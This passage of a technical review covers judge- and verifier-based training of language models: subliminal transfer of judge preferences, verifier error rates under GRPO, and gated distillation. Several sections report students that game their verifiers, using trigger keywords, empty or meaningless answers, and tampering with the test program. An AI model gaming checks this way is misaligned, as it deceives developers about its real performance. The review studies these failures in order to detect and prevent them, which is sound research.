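Magistrali and colleagues report that the effect can grow if the trained student writes new lists for a second round. The gap grew by 42% to 65% when they fine-tuned students on the preferred lists alone, but it shrank for all three animals when they used DPO.

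Subtracting the neutral score makes this design more favourable to transfer than ordinary judging, because a real judge's score would include the part that all judges share. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* reports that this shared part accounts for 96% to 99.6% of a judge's effect in its experiments.

Magistrali and colleagues also tried a judge that chose between two lists by answering with a letter. When the bias was only in the system prompt, the win rates for all three animals fell, to 0%, 12% and 34%, when they should have risen if the preference had been passed on. A judge that had learned the preference from number lists did better for lions and pandas but not for cats. This test is the closest to an ordinary verdict, and it gives little evidence that a preference can pass through number lists that way.

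Ordinary answers may carry more. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, applied almost the same score to existing preference datasets. For a system prompt $s$, a user prompt $p$ and a response $r$, they calculate

$$\Delta(p, r) = \log p_M(r \mid s, p) - \log p_M(r \mid p),$$

then keep the pairs in which the preferred response beats the rejected one by the most on this measure. Each pair has only a slight connection to $s$, but the connections add up over many pairs. When $s$ told the model to answer in Spanish, students trained on the selected pairs did so, although the data contained no Spanish.

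These effects passed between model families, probably because different models interpret real sentences in similar ways. So although unrelated judges failed to pass on their preferences through meaningless lists, they may still do so through normal answers.

### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* repeated the experiment with judges told that they loved being rude, harsh or persuasive, paired with judges told that they loved being polite, gentle or neutral, respectively. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. Each of the twelve settings had 40 pairs of students. The table gives the average $S$ divided by its standard deviation across pairs, which measures how consistent a shift was but not how large. An asterisk marks a statistically clear result.

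| Judges | Llama, words | Llama, numbers | Qwen, words | Qwen, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude and polite | −0.06 | −0.01 | 0.20 | −0.57* |
| Harsh and gentle | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.95* | 0.62* |
| Persuasive and neutral | 0.10 | 0.51* | 0.42* | −0.41* |

Four of the six clear shifts were in the judge's direction and two were against it. In one of those two, the rude judge's student described itself as less rude than its partner did.

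The researchers had first settled how to measure absorption and transfer using the animal settings, so these results test their predictions. The three settings with the weakest absorption showed no transfer at any point, and in the other nine, transfer began in the direction that absorption predicted. By the end of training, though, the correlation between absorption and transfer was only 0.14.

The paper concludes that undesirable dispositions "reach the student's answers", but its evidence is the probabilities the student gave to fixed replies about its own manner. The researchers used these to work out which reply the student would choose. Those choices moved with the judge in three Qwen settings, by at most one percentage point. The researchers did not measure whether the students wrote ruder answers to ordinary questions.

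The paired prompts also contain different adjectives, so the doubt about loved and hated animals applies here too. If the adjective matters more than the attitude, warning a judge against rudeness might have a similar effect. Repeating the experiment with judges prompted to hate rudeness would test this.

### What a developer could measure before training

Real scorers have preferences nobody intended. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten widely used reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model built on Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love", and one built on Llama gave its top scores to versions of "Freedom". The same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

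The only answers a developer needs to measure emission and absorption are a sample from the starting student. The developer can score them with the judge under two opposite instructions, such as to love rudeness and to love politeness, and check whether the difference in scores favours answers that would move the student. This requires the judge's log-probabilities, the student's weights and a guess about which traits to test. The test shows how a disposition would affect the scores if the judge had it, but not whether the judge has it.

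*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) avoids the guess by searching for the system prompt that best explains a dataset. Its method, SALVE, first adjusts a set of artificial tokens until the untrained model predicts the data well. It then has the model put those tokens into words and keeps the sentences that fit the data best. On number lists from teachers that preferred a particular animal, 18 of the 20 prompts SALVE recovered named the right animal, and none of seven standard search methods ever found it.

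SALVE also worked on preference data selected by Aden-Ali and colleagues' method. But it found traits in some datasets that did not pass those traits on, so a positive result is a reason to test further, not proof of harm. GRPO has no fixed dataset to search, because the student keeps writing new answers. A developer would have to build one from the judge's rankings of early answers, which Hu and colleagues did not try.

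*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes less compute. It adds the average activations from a dataset to a model that hasn't been trained on that dataset, then measures how the model's answers change. For a dataset that raised Qwen3-14B's preference for pandas from 13.4% to 30.0%, the method predicted 25.8%. For another, it predicted that the preference for New York would rise from 75.8% to 83.0%, but training lowered it to 3.4%. The paper also used the strength of added activations that gave the best result, which a developer could not identify in advance.

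The most direct check is a set of short trial runs that compare the intended judge with a replacement. One pair of students is not enough, because $S$ could vary by 0.1 or more between random seeds in the same setting, far more than the average effect. The researchers recommend at least eight pairs. Choosing a judge that isn't a copy of the student takes much less work, though it may not stop preferences that can pass between model families through ordinary answers.

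## Verifiers that accept wrong answers or reject right ones

Verifiers often make mistakes, and researchers can count them because each verdict is either right or wrong. Errors are harder to measure when a judge scores answers by its own preferences, since there is often no correct score for comparison.

### How each kind of verifier fails

An answer matcher extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with the reference by fixed rules. It rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it often rejects a right one in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" where the reference has "3 hours". Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used matchers on maths problems. More than 99% of the answers the matchers accepted were right, but the matchers rejected about 14% of right answers on average. They rejected more right answers from stronger models,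 because those models solve problems whose answers are complicated expressions.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 maths answers that a matcher had rejected. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of them (38.5%) were right, and the researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found that 199 were. The matcher most often rejected right answers because of ordinary words in the answer, formatting or notation. The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, whereas the false-negative rate is a share of right answers. The model that wrote the answers produced about a million in total, so if nearly all the others passed, the matcher rejected roughly 10% of right answers.

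Test suites for computer programs tend to err by accepting wrong answers, because a wrong program can pass if no test covers its mistake. According to *Checking the Checkers*, giving a set of short programming problems 80 times as many tests lowered models' measured pass rates by as much as 28.9%. For 28.5% of a sample of real software bugs, an automated attacker found a wrong fix that passed the tests.

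A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. If a careless translation into formal language assumes that some number is both above 5 and below 3, any conclusion follows and a worthless proof will pass. *Checking the Checkers* audits five proof benchmarks and reports 4,833 possible defects, 398 of them confirmed by machine. Some defects made a problem trivial or impossible.

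Model-based verifiers are language models that compare an answer with the reference answer. They handle unusual wording better, but many accept wrong answers too often. On MATH500, one accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based matcher accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones.

These tendencies have exceptions. When language models wrote tests for software repairs, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the reference fix. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for maths, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones, although the wrong answers in that evaluation were artificial.

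### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a verifier's errors are random. Let $\rho_+$ be its false-positive rate and $\rho_-$ its false-negative rate. A right answer then earns an average reward of $1-\rho_-$ and a wrong one earns $\rho_+$. The difference, which statisticians call Youden's index, is

$$J = 1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-.$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. In a large group where a share $a$ of the answers is right, that average is $a(1-\rho_-) + (1-a)\rho_+$. After the subtraction, right answers average $(1-a)J$ and wrong ones average $-aJ$. A perfect verifier has $J = 1$, so random errors multiply both averages by $J$.

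For the matcher above, $J$ is 1 − 0 − 0.104, or about 0.90. For the model verifier it is 1 − 0.336 − 0.162, or about 0.50.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which verification errors change too. This makes little difference if the student solves a problem half the time. The gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers then falls from 2 to 1.80 with the matcher and 1.02 with the model verifier, close to what $J$ predicts. Lenient verifiers do the most damage on hard problems. If the student solves a problem only 10% of the time, the model verifier leaves 31% of the gap, because most of the rewards go to wrong answers.

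Developers often have a model recheck the answers that a matcher rejects, which can lower $J$. If the two verifiers above made independent errors, the combination would reject only 1.7% of right answers, but it would accept 33.6% of wrong ones, and $J$ would fall from 0.90 to 0.65. The combination helps only if the second verifier is strict. Huang and colleagues used one strict enough to keep the combined precision above 98%, and it raised a student's average maths score from 55.0% to 57.3%.

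False negatives also waste whole groups of answers. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' training runs, the matcher marked every answer wrong in half of the groups, so the student learned nothing from them. According to language-model checks, only 35% of all groups had no right answer.

### Does noise change only the speed of learning?

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO mathematically with random errors. The model predicts that the student improves if $J$ is positive, drifts if $J$ is zero and gets worse if $J$ is negative. When $J$ is positive, its size affects the student's learning speed but not its final accuracy.

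They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the verdicts of the test suites at random. The model solved 12.8% of held-out problems before training. The results after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs, were:

| $J$ | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Right answers rejected (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 18.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 70 | 16.0 |
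| 0.3 | 70 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 0.0 | 50 | 50 | 13.4 |
| −0.1 | 60 | 50 | 0.2 |

The direction of learning matches the prediction, and the last row shows how steep the drop is once $J$ is even slightly negative.

At the same $J$ of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The early stage of training explains this better than the formula for learning speed that Rad and colleagues say it supports. Their formula describes the late stage, when nearly all answers are right, and predicts that false negatives do more harm there. Early on, with groups of eight and a problem the student solves 13% of the time, GRPO's average push towards right answers is about 25% stronger if all the errors are false negatives than if they are all false positives.

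In other experiments, too, false positives mostly did more harm than false negatives. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks with a clean verifier, 47.8% when the verifier rejected 10% of right answers, and 46.8% when it accepted 10% of wrong ones. In the next experiment, however, one of the models, OLMo3-7B, did worse with false negatives.

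The claim that noise affects only speed is less certain. All of Rad and colleagues' noisy runs ended below the clean one, and they acknowledge that their training was too short to show where the runs would level off. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the claim by training two small Qwen models on school maths with noisy rewards. The accuracy gap between noisy and clean rewards persisted when the researchers sampled many more answers per problem. This doesn't refute the theory, because sampling more answers is not quite the same as training for more steps. But Rad and colleagues themselves predict a lasting gap when training includes a KL penalty. The student then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a smaller $J$ moves that point closer to the original model.

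Some students improve even when $J$ is zero. *Checking the Checkers* reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one possibility is memorisation, since the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of the benchmark's problems from the first 60% of their text. A good score on MATH500 is therefore weak evidence that a verifier was accurate enough.

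If a developer knows the verifier's error rates, replacing each reward $r$ with $(r-\rho_+)/J$ makes the average reward 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. Here $\rho_+$ is the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts, and $J$ is 1 minus the sum of $\rho_+$ and the share of right answers it rejects. GRPO's normalisation would cancel this change, so *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) applies its correction after normalisation, using error rates estimated from a small labelled set. The correction assumes that $J$ is positive and that the errors are random, so it can't remove an error that the student has learned to trigger.

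### An error the student can trigger

Egashira and colleagues ran the clearest experiment on such errors. They trained models to add and subtract long decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check every answer exactly, and they added one kind of error at a time to the checker. The table shows the models' accuracy on new problems, in percent.

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
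|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 20% of right answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
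| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors slowed learning and usually lowered the final score by a few points. The systematic false positives did far more damage. Once nearly every answer contained the keyword or fell within the tolerance, nearly all of them got the same reward, so GRPO had almost no differences in reward to learn from.

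The two keywords had different effects because students learned a different habit with each. A student that learned to start with "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, so its accuracy stopped rising but didn't collapse. A student that learned to mention "python" stopped doing the arithmetic and instead wrote imitation code with an invented output.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage. If a trigger $t$ appears in $n$ answers, they average the advantages $a_1, \dots, a_n$ that those answers would have with a perfect verifier:

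$$C(t) = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n}{n}.$$

Suppose two of four answers are right, so the true advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the trigger appears in one right answer and both wrong ones, $C(t)$ is −1/3, so rewarding the trigger favours behaviour that usually fails.

They then trained 51 more students, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau. When the advantage was negative, the result depended on how common the phrase was before training. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers, and the student trained with it ended up repeating its instructions and solving 2% of problems. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but appeared in only 5.9% of answers. The phrase disappeared, and the student solved 89% of problems.

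A verifier's initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how well the student will do. In one test, Egashira and colleagues narrowed the verifier's range so that it accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. Fewer wrong answers passed at the start, but the students did worse, probably because the reward now pushed them to overestimate or underestimate. The risk also depends on the student. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the verifier's error involving that word had no effect on it.

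Systematic false negatives barely affected arithmetic accuracy in most runs, but they changed how the students wrote. When the verifier rejected every answer written in English, the Qwen student learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo student added repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

Using the correct verifier on every tenth step prevented most of the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. In most of these runs, the students still used the trigger but combined it with correct working.

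Real false positives are sometimes harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared students trained on the original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems, with students trained on stricter tests. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out problems differed by only 0.20 points. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the false positives did not increase over 800 steps, so the students apparently had not found a general way to produce them.

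### Students that learned to satisfy a model verifier

Model-based verifiers have weaknesses that are easier to find. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to verify maths answers, which made it more accurate on a fixed test set. They used it to recheck answers a matcher had rejected, and trained a Qwen2.5-7B student on the combined verdicts. After about 450 steps, the training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's rating of the student's answers fell. The student had learned to give meaningless answers that the verifier accepted.

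With the fine-tuned verifier, the student's best checkpoint averaged 55.6%, compared with 57.3% when the verifier was the same small model without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned verifier was a worse source of rewards even though it was more accurate. The untuned model also accepted many meaningless answers when the researchers supplied them. This student had not discovered those answers during training, but a stronger one might.

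*Checking the Checkers* describes students that stopped answering. When the verifier was a model that gave yes-or-no verdicts on maths answers, training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs. Of the wrong answers it accepted, 88% were empty, and the students had converged on these within about 170 steps. In another study, 94% of a student's outputs shrank to only a short phrase of the kind that usually introduces a solution.

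These collapses are easy to see, but a student that usually answers normally and uses the trick only on problems it can't solve would be harder to catch. The best warning sign is a growing gap between the training reward and an independent check, as in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

Verifiers that give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning seem harder to fool. In Huang and colleagues' main tests, two such verifiers accepted at most 1.1% of any one type of deceptive answer, while some models that wrote out their reasoning accepted more than half. A student trained with one of the direct verifiers showed no sign of exploiting it. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more chance to influence the verdict.

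Retraining a verifier on known tricks also helps, but only partly. In the study with the empty answers, retraining cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all the collapses. But a new search still found inputs that the retrained verifiers accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

### How clean is a filtered training set?

In off-policy distillation, a verifier's errors reach the student through the solutions it lets into the training set. Suppose the teacher is right with probability $a$ and the errors are random. A share $a(1-\rho_-)$ of all solutions is right and accepted, and a share $(1-a)\rho_+$ is wrong and accepted. The purity of the filtered set, meaning the proportion of it that is right, is therefore

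$$\text{purity} = \frac{a(1-\rho_-)}{a(1-\rho_-) + (1-a)\rho_+}.$$

With the model verifier described earlier, purity is 0.478/(0.478 + 0.144), or about 77%, when the teacher is right 57% of the time. If the teacher is right only 20% of the time, purity is about 38%, so most of the "verified" solutions are wrong. The table compares three verifiers.

| Verifier | $J$ | Right solutions kept (%) | Purity, teacher right 57% (%) | Purity, teacher right 20% (%) |
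|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matcher | 0.90 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Model verifier | 0.50 | 84 | 77 | 38 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 61 | 98 | 88 |

The last two verifiers have a similar $J$ but produce very different training sets. Filtering multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by $(1-\rho_-)/\rho_+$, which is 2.5 for the model verifier and 30 for AceMath-7B-RM. For a developer filtering solutions, false positives are therefore the main concern. False negatives waste some of the teacher's work, which is usually a smaller problem.

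The average also doesn't show where the mistakes are. Suppose the teacher gets 94% of the easy questions right and 20% of the hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Its overall accuracy is 57% and the model verifier still gives a purity of 77%, but 93% of the wrong solutions in the set are for hard questions, where the student most needs correct ones.

In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) compared how the same verifier errors affect reinforcement learning and choosing between answers, using the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on school maths. When Hou flipped 10% of the verdicts at random, two reinforcement learning runs kept 91% and 106% of the gain from a perfect verifier. Picking one of 32 answers with the same noisy verifier kept only 57% of the possible gain. If just one of the 32 is right, about three wrong ones will also pass, so the chosen answer will probably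 be wrong.

Hou attributes part of this difference to GRPO's normalisation, mistakenly claiming that it cancels the factor $J$ exactly. The random flips also add to the standard deviation, so in a large group with half the answers right, 10% flips still reduce the average gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers from 2 to 1.6. Hou's other explanations are more convincing, namely that training averages the errors over many answers and that the Adam optimiser largely compensates for a uniformly weaker signal.

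### Does checking the teacher's solutions help the student?

In the most thorough public test, removing wrong solutions did not produce a better student, though developers usually assume it will. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 solutions, applied different filters and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 of the solutions that remained. The table gives the students' scores after training on maths solutions.

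| Filter | Average over maths, code and science (%) | Maths only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, all 63,200 solutions | 41.9 | 65.6 |
| Random half | 41.6 | 64.8 |
| Shortest answers | 41.1 | 63.7 |
| Solutions that a GPT model judged correct | 40.0 | 61.4 |

In maths, selecting solutions by checking them gave a score 3.4 points lower than choosing half of them at random. The difference is about 2.4 times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. In code and science, some filters did better than the random half, but none clearly beat keeping everything. Guha and colleagues left answer filtering out of their final recipe, which produced one of the best open-data models of its size at the time.

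Guha and colleagues don't explain why verification did so poorly, but a likely reason is that it removes hard problems, which the teacher fails more often and verifiers tend to misjudge more often. *Checking the Checkers* mentions a verifier without reference answers that rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest quarter. In Guha and colleagues' tests, choosing harder questions improved code results by several points, so a filter that favours easy ones would reduce that gain. Verification also discards solutions with wrong final answers, which can contain many useful steps. In the geometry experiment, most of the filter's benefit came from removing unfinished solutions.

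Wrong solutions could still be harmful despite this result. DeepSeek-R1 was a strong teacher, and its mistakes may have been too varied for the student to learn a pattern from them. Unfiltered training would probably go much worse with a teacher that is right 20% of the time. Guha and colleagues also measured only accuracy, so they would have missed any bad habit that didn't change test scores.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

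Even a perfect answer matcher accepts lucky guesses. Suppose a teacher knows the answers to 40% of a set of multiple-choice questions and guesses the rest from four options. It will get 55% right, but 15 of every 55 accepted solutions, or 27%, will contain reasoning that doesn't support the answer. The purity formula gives the same result if a lucky guess counts as a false positive, with $\rho_+ = 0.25$ and $\rho_- = 0$. Lucky guesses are much rarer when questions have open-ended numerical answers.

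Students can also learn a shortcut that the verifier always accepts. *Checking the Checkers* describes a logic benchmark in which the model must find the general rule behind a set of labelled examples. The verifier checked only whether the proposed rule gave each example the correct label. Models trained with reinforcement learning learned to list the examples and their labels instead of finding a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. A stricter verifier, which also checked the answer on an equivalent version of the task, kept the reward close to the models' true performance.

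Models that score each step of the reasoning also have biases. In one study, a student lost 43% of the reward it had gained from such a model when researchers rephrased its answers, because it had partly learned to use wording that the model scored highly. In another, using a step-scoring model as the reward lowered a student's accuracy on school maths from 71% to 31%.

A teacher's shortcuts can get through a filter in the same way. *Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment in which students could earn reward by tampering with the program that tested their code. Researchers first distilled six models on a teacher's solutions, 1.2% of which contained such tampering. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Two of the eight models that skipped distillation also learned to cheat, but their performance only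 stopped improving.

The experiment used too few models to show that distillation made cheating more common, though distillation may have made the cheating more damaging. Keeping only the teacher's solutions that really solved the problem, instead of all those that passed the test program, removed the inherited cheating. That filter would have barely changed the size of the training set or the teacher's measured accuracy, so a developer could easily have judged it unnecessary.

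## Using a verifier to decide when to trust the teacher

A verifier can also determine when, or how strongly, a student should follow its teacher, and several methods from 2026 use one this way. In on-policy distillation the teacher grades every token, but its grades can be wrong, especially after the student has made a mistake, as the geometry experiment suggested. A verifier gives only one verdict per answer, but in maths and programming that verdict is usually more reliable. The two also tend to fail in different places. Errors in the student's working can make the teacher's grades wrong without affecting an answer matcher, while a matcher can misjudge an answer written in unusual notation that the teacher would handle correctly.

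### When the teacher and the verifier disagree

Let $G$ be the average of the usual log-ratio over an answer of length $L$:

$$G = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log \frac{p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

If $G$ is positive, the teacher gives the whole answer a higher probability than the student does, and in that sense favours it. Plain on-policy distillation then has these effects:

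| | Teacher favours the answer | Teacher disfavours the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Student's answer is right | Right answer becomes more likely | Right answer becomes less likely |
| Student's answer is wrong | Wrong answer becomes more likely | Wrong answer becomes less likely |

In the top right and bottom left cells, the teacher's signal conflicts with the verifier's result. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, discard the answers in those two cells. Their student was Qwen3-8B-Base, and the teacher was the same model after GRPO training on maths. The student averaged 49.43% on seven maths benchmarks, compared with 44.34% under plain distillation. With a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek student, the average was 69.34%, compared with 64.43%.

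The explanation is less convincing than the scores. $G$ was negative for 94% of the Qwen student's answers, mostly because the tokens were sampled from the student. On average, a model assigns higher probability to its own samples than another model does, so the expected teacher-to-student log-ratio can't be positive. Many correct answers therefore count as "disfavoured" even though nothing in the teacher's probabilities marks them as bad.

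The filter discarded 48.6% of answers on average. Since the teacher favoured only about 6% of all answers, right answers must have made up at least 88% of what the filter discarded. The student therefore trained mostly on wrong answers, which it learned to avoid. Gan and colleagues also trained a student only on the discarded answers, and that student reached 43.41%, less than a point below plain distillation. Most of the "misleading" guidance was therefore still useful.

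### Testing the teacher on each prompt

In *Verify Before You Distill*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) test the teacher on each prompt before the student learns from it. The teacher generates three answers, and a verifier checks them. If at least two are right, the student trains on that prompt with plain on-policy distillation. Otherwise, the student trains without the teacher, using a version of GRPO in which the reward is the verifier's verdicts on the student's four answers.

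The students were Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each learned maths, code or instruction following from a copy of itself that GRPO had trained in that domain. Over seven benchmarks, the 4B students averaged 54.57% with plain distillation and 56.67% with gated distillation, while the 35B students averaged 62.44% and 63.53%. The clearest gain was on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Plain distillation raised the 35B student's score there only from 60.0% to 60.2%, while gated distillation raised it to 64.0%.

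A separate comparison on maths shows how much of the gain came from ignoring the teacher and how much from GRPO.

| When the teacher fails the test | 4B student (%) | 35B student (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Use the teacher anyway (plain distillation) | 62.20 | 71.60 |
| Skip the prompt | 63.52 | 71.67 |
| Use GRPO | 64.67 | 72.27 |

Skipping the prompts made almost no difference for the 35B student, so nearly all of its small gain came from GRPO. When one student learned all three domains together, skipping worked better than GRPO at 4B and slightly worse at 35B.

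The teacher's own confidence is a poor substitute for a verifier, though it would take fewer resources to check. On code, it separated prompts the teacher usually solved from the rest with an AUC of only 0.51, where guessing gives 0.50. On maths, the AUC was 0.73. A rival method, TrOPD, needs no verifier. It limits the teacher's influence at tokens where teacher and student disagree strongly, and it averaged 56.51% at 4B, almost the same as the gated students.

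The test also measures the teacher on text the teacher wrote itself. A teacher that solves a problem from scratch but can't recover from a student's mistake will pass, and the student will then receive all of its bad feedback.

### Using the teacher only where it agrees with the verifier

Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation*, check each of the student's answers instead of each prompt. The student writes several answers, the verifier scores them, and the program calculates the GRPO advantage $A_i$ of each. It then compares the total log-probability that the teacher ($L_T$) and the student ($L_S$) give the answer. The answer counts in the distillation loss only if

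$$(A_i > 0 \text{ and } L_T > L_S) \quad \text{or} \quad (A_i \le 0 \text{ and } L_T < L_S).$$

The teacher was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the student was the 1.5B version. With answers limited to 1,024 tokens, the student averaged 46.94% with the gate and 44.02% without it across six tests of maths, coding and instruction following. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the averages were 53.74% and 50.90%.

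Under this formula, if every answer in a group is right, every advantage is zero, and the gate treats the answers as wrong. It then keeps those the teacher disfavours, so training can make right answers less likely on prompts the student has mastered. Gan and colleagues avoid this by using the verifier's verdict itself.

Reward gating also doesn't help every student model. When Zhang, Sun and colleagues tried it on their own students, it raised the 4B model's average from 54.57% to 56.29% but lowered the 35B model's average from 62.44% to 62.06%.

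A whole answer usually contains some tokens that the teacher favours and others that it disfavours. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward*, therefore apply the table to each token. The verifier sets the direction of the update and the teacher sets its size:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} \max\big(0,\ \log (p_T/p_S)\big) & \text{if the answer is right,} \\ -\max\big(0,\ \log (p_S/p_T)\big) & \text{if the answer is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

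Plain distillation discourages tokens to which the teacher gives a lower probability than the student does, and encourages tokens to which it gives a higher one. The rule skips the discouraged tokens in right answers and the encouraged tokens in wrong answers.

The rule blocked 40% to 50% of all tokens throughout training. On six maths benchmarks, a Qwen3-4B student scored 49.1% with the rule and 47.8% with plain distillation, while a 1.7B student scored 22.8% and 20.9%. Training the 4B student on only the blocked tokens gave 44.6%, above the untrained model's 42.0%. This result supports the table better than the whole-answer experiment does, because the blocked tokens were clearly less useful than the others.

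But the rule also blocks some good advice, such as the teacher's encouragement of correct steps before the first mistake in a wrong answer.

### Moving the target instead of blocking it

Shi, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation*, keep all of the teacher's feedback and adjust its strength. They compare the teacher with a reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, which is a frozen copy of the student from before training. For each answer $y_i$ in a group, they calculate how strongly the teacher prefers it relative to the reference:

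$$D_i = \log \frac{p_T(y_i \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}.$$

The number $c$ is the correlation within the group between $D_i$ and the verifier's verdicts. It is close to 1 if the answers that the teacher prefers are the right ones, and negative if they tend to be wrong. The student then trains towards this target at every position:

$$q(v) \propto p_T(v)^{1+\lambda c}\; p_{\text{ref}}(v)^{-\lambda c}.$$

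The target lies beyond the teacher, further from the student's starting point, when $c$ is positive, and between the teacher and that starting point when $c$ is negative. The best value of $\lambda$ that Shi and colleagues tried was 0.25.

The method weakens a bad teacher's influence but never removes it. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and the reference gives one of them probability 0.20 while the teacher gives it 0.50. The target for that token is 0.59 when $c = 1$ and 0.41 when $c = -1$. Even at $c = -1$, when the teacher prefers exactly the wrong answers, the student moves most of the way from the reference's probability to the teacher's.

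With an RL-trained Qwen3-4B as the teacher, the averages on eight maths benchmarks were:

| Method | Qwen3-4B student (%) | Qwen3-1.7B student (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain on-policy distillation | 64.71 | 50.88 |
| Plain distillation plus GRPO | 64.75 | 50.97 |
| Target always beyond the teacher ($c = 1$) | 65.25 | 52.34 |
| Target adjusted by the verifier | 66.38 | 53.32 |

Simply adding the GRPO loss barely helped. For the smaller student, more than half of the gain came from moving the target beyond the teacher, which doesn't need a verifier.

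In about 65% of groups, the four answers were all right or all wrong, so there was no correlation to calculate. For these groups, Shi and colleagues set the target beyond the teacher by the full amount, even when every answer was wrong and there was no evidence to justify the extra trust in the teacher. Using groups of eight answers reduced the 65% share slightly and gave similar scores.

### Checking whether the teacher can recover

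*Knowing When to Teach* (Cho, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing what went wrong in the geometry experiment. The researchers use self-distillation to teach maths in ten languages, and put the English problem and its solution in the teacher's context. In one Korean answer, the student kept writing that a dodecagon has ten sides. The teacher predicted the correct number, twelve, the first two times, but later predicted ten as well.

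Their method has two steps. It first looks for the point at which the teacher starts to follow the student, using the average log-ratio so far:

$$C_t = \exp\left(\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t-1} \log\frac{p_T(y_s)}{p_S(y_s)}\right).$$

Early in an answer, a teacher that has seen the solution often gives the student's tokens a much lower probability than the student does, so $C_t$ is well below 1. The program cuts off the student's answer where $C_t$ first stays above 0.9 for four tokens in a row. The teacher then continues from the cutoff, and a verifier checks its final answer. If that answer is right, the student trains on its own text before the cutoff; otherwise, the program discards the whole attempt.

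On a difficult multilingual maths test, overall accuracy was higher than with plain self-distillation for all three Qwen3 models: 11.60% against 9.60% for the 1.7B model, 17.79% against 16.72% for the 4B, and 25.12% against 22.37% for the 8B. The gains were most consistent in languages such as Telugu, Swahili and Korean. In English, the 4B and 8B models did worse than with plain self-distillation.

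The next table separates the two steps for the 1.7B model. The first row is a version of self-distillation that also gives the teacher the English problem and solution.

| Student text used for training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Whole answer | 9.95 |
| Text before the cutoff, without checking the teacher | 10.76 |
| Text before the cutoff, only if the teacher fails | 10.21 |
| Text before the cutoff, only if the teacher succeeds | 11.60 |

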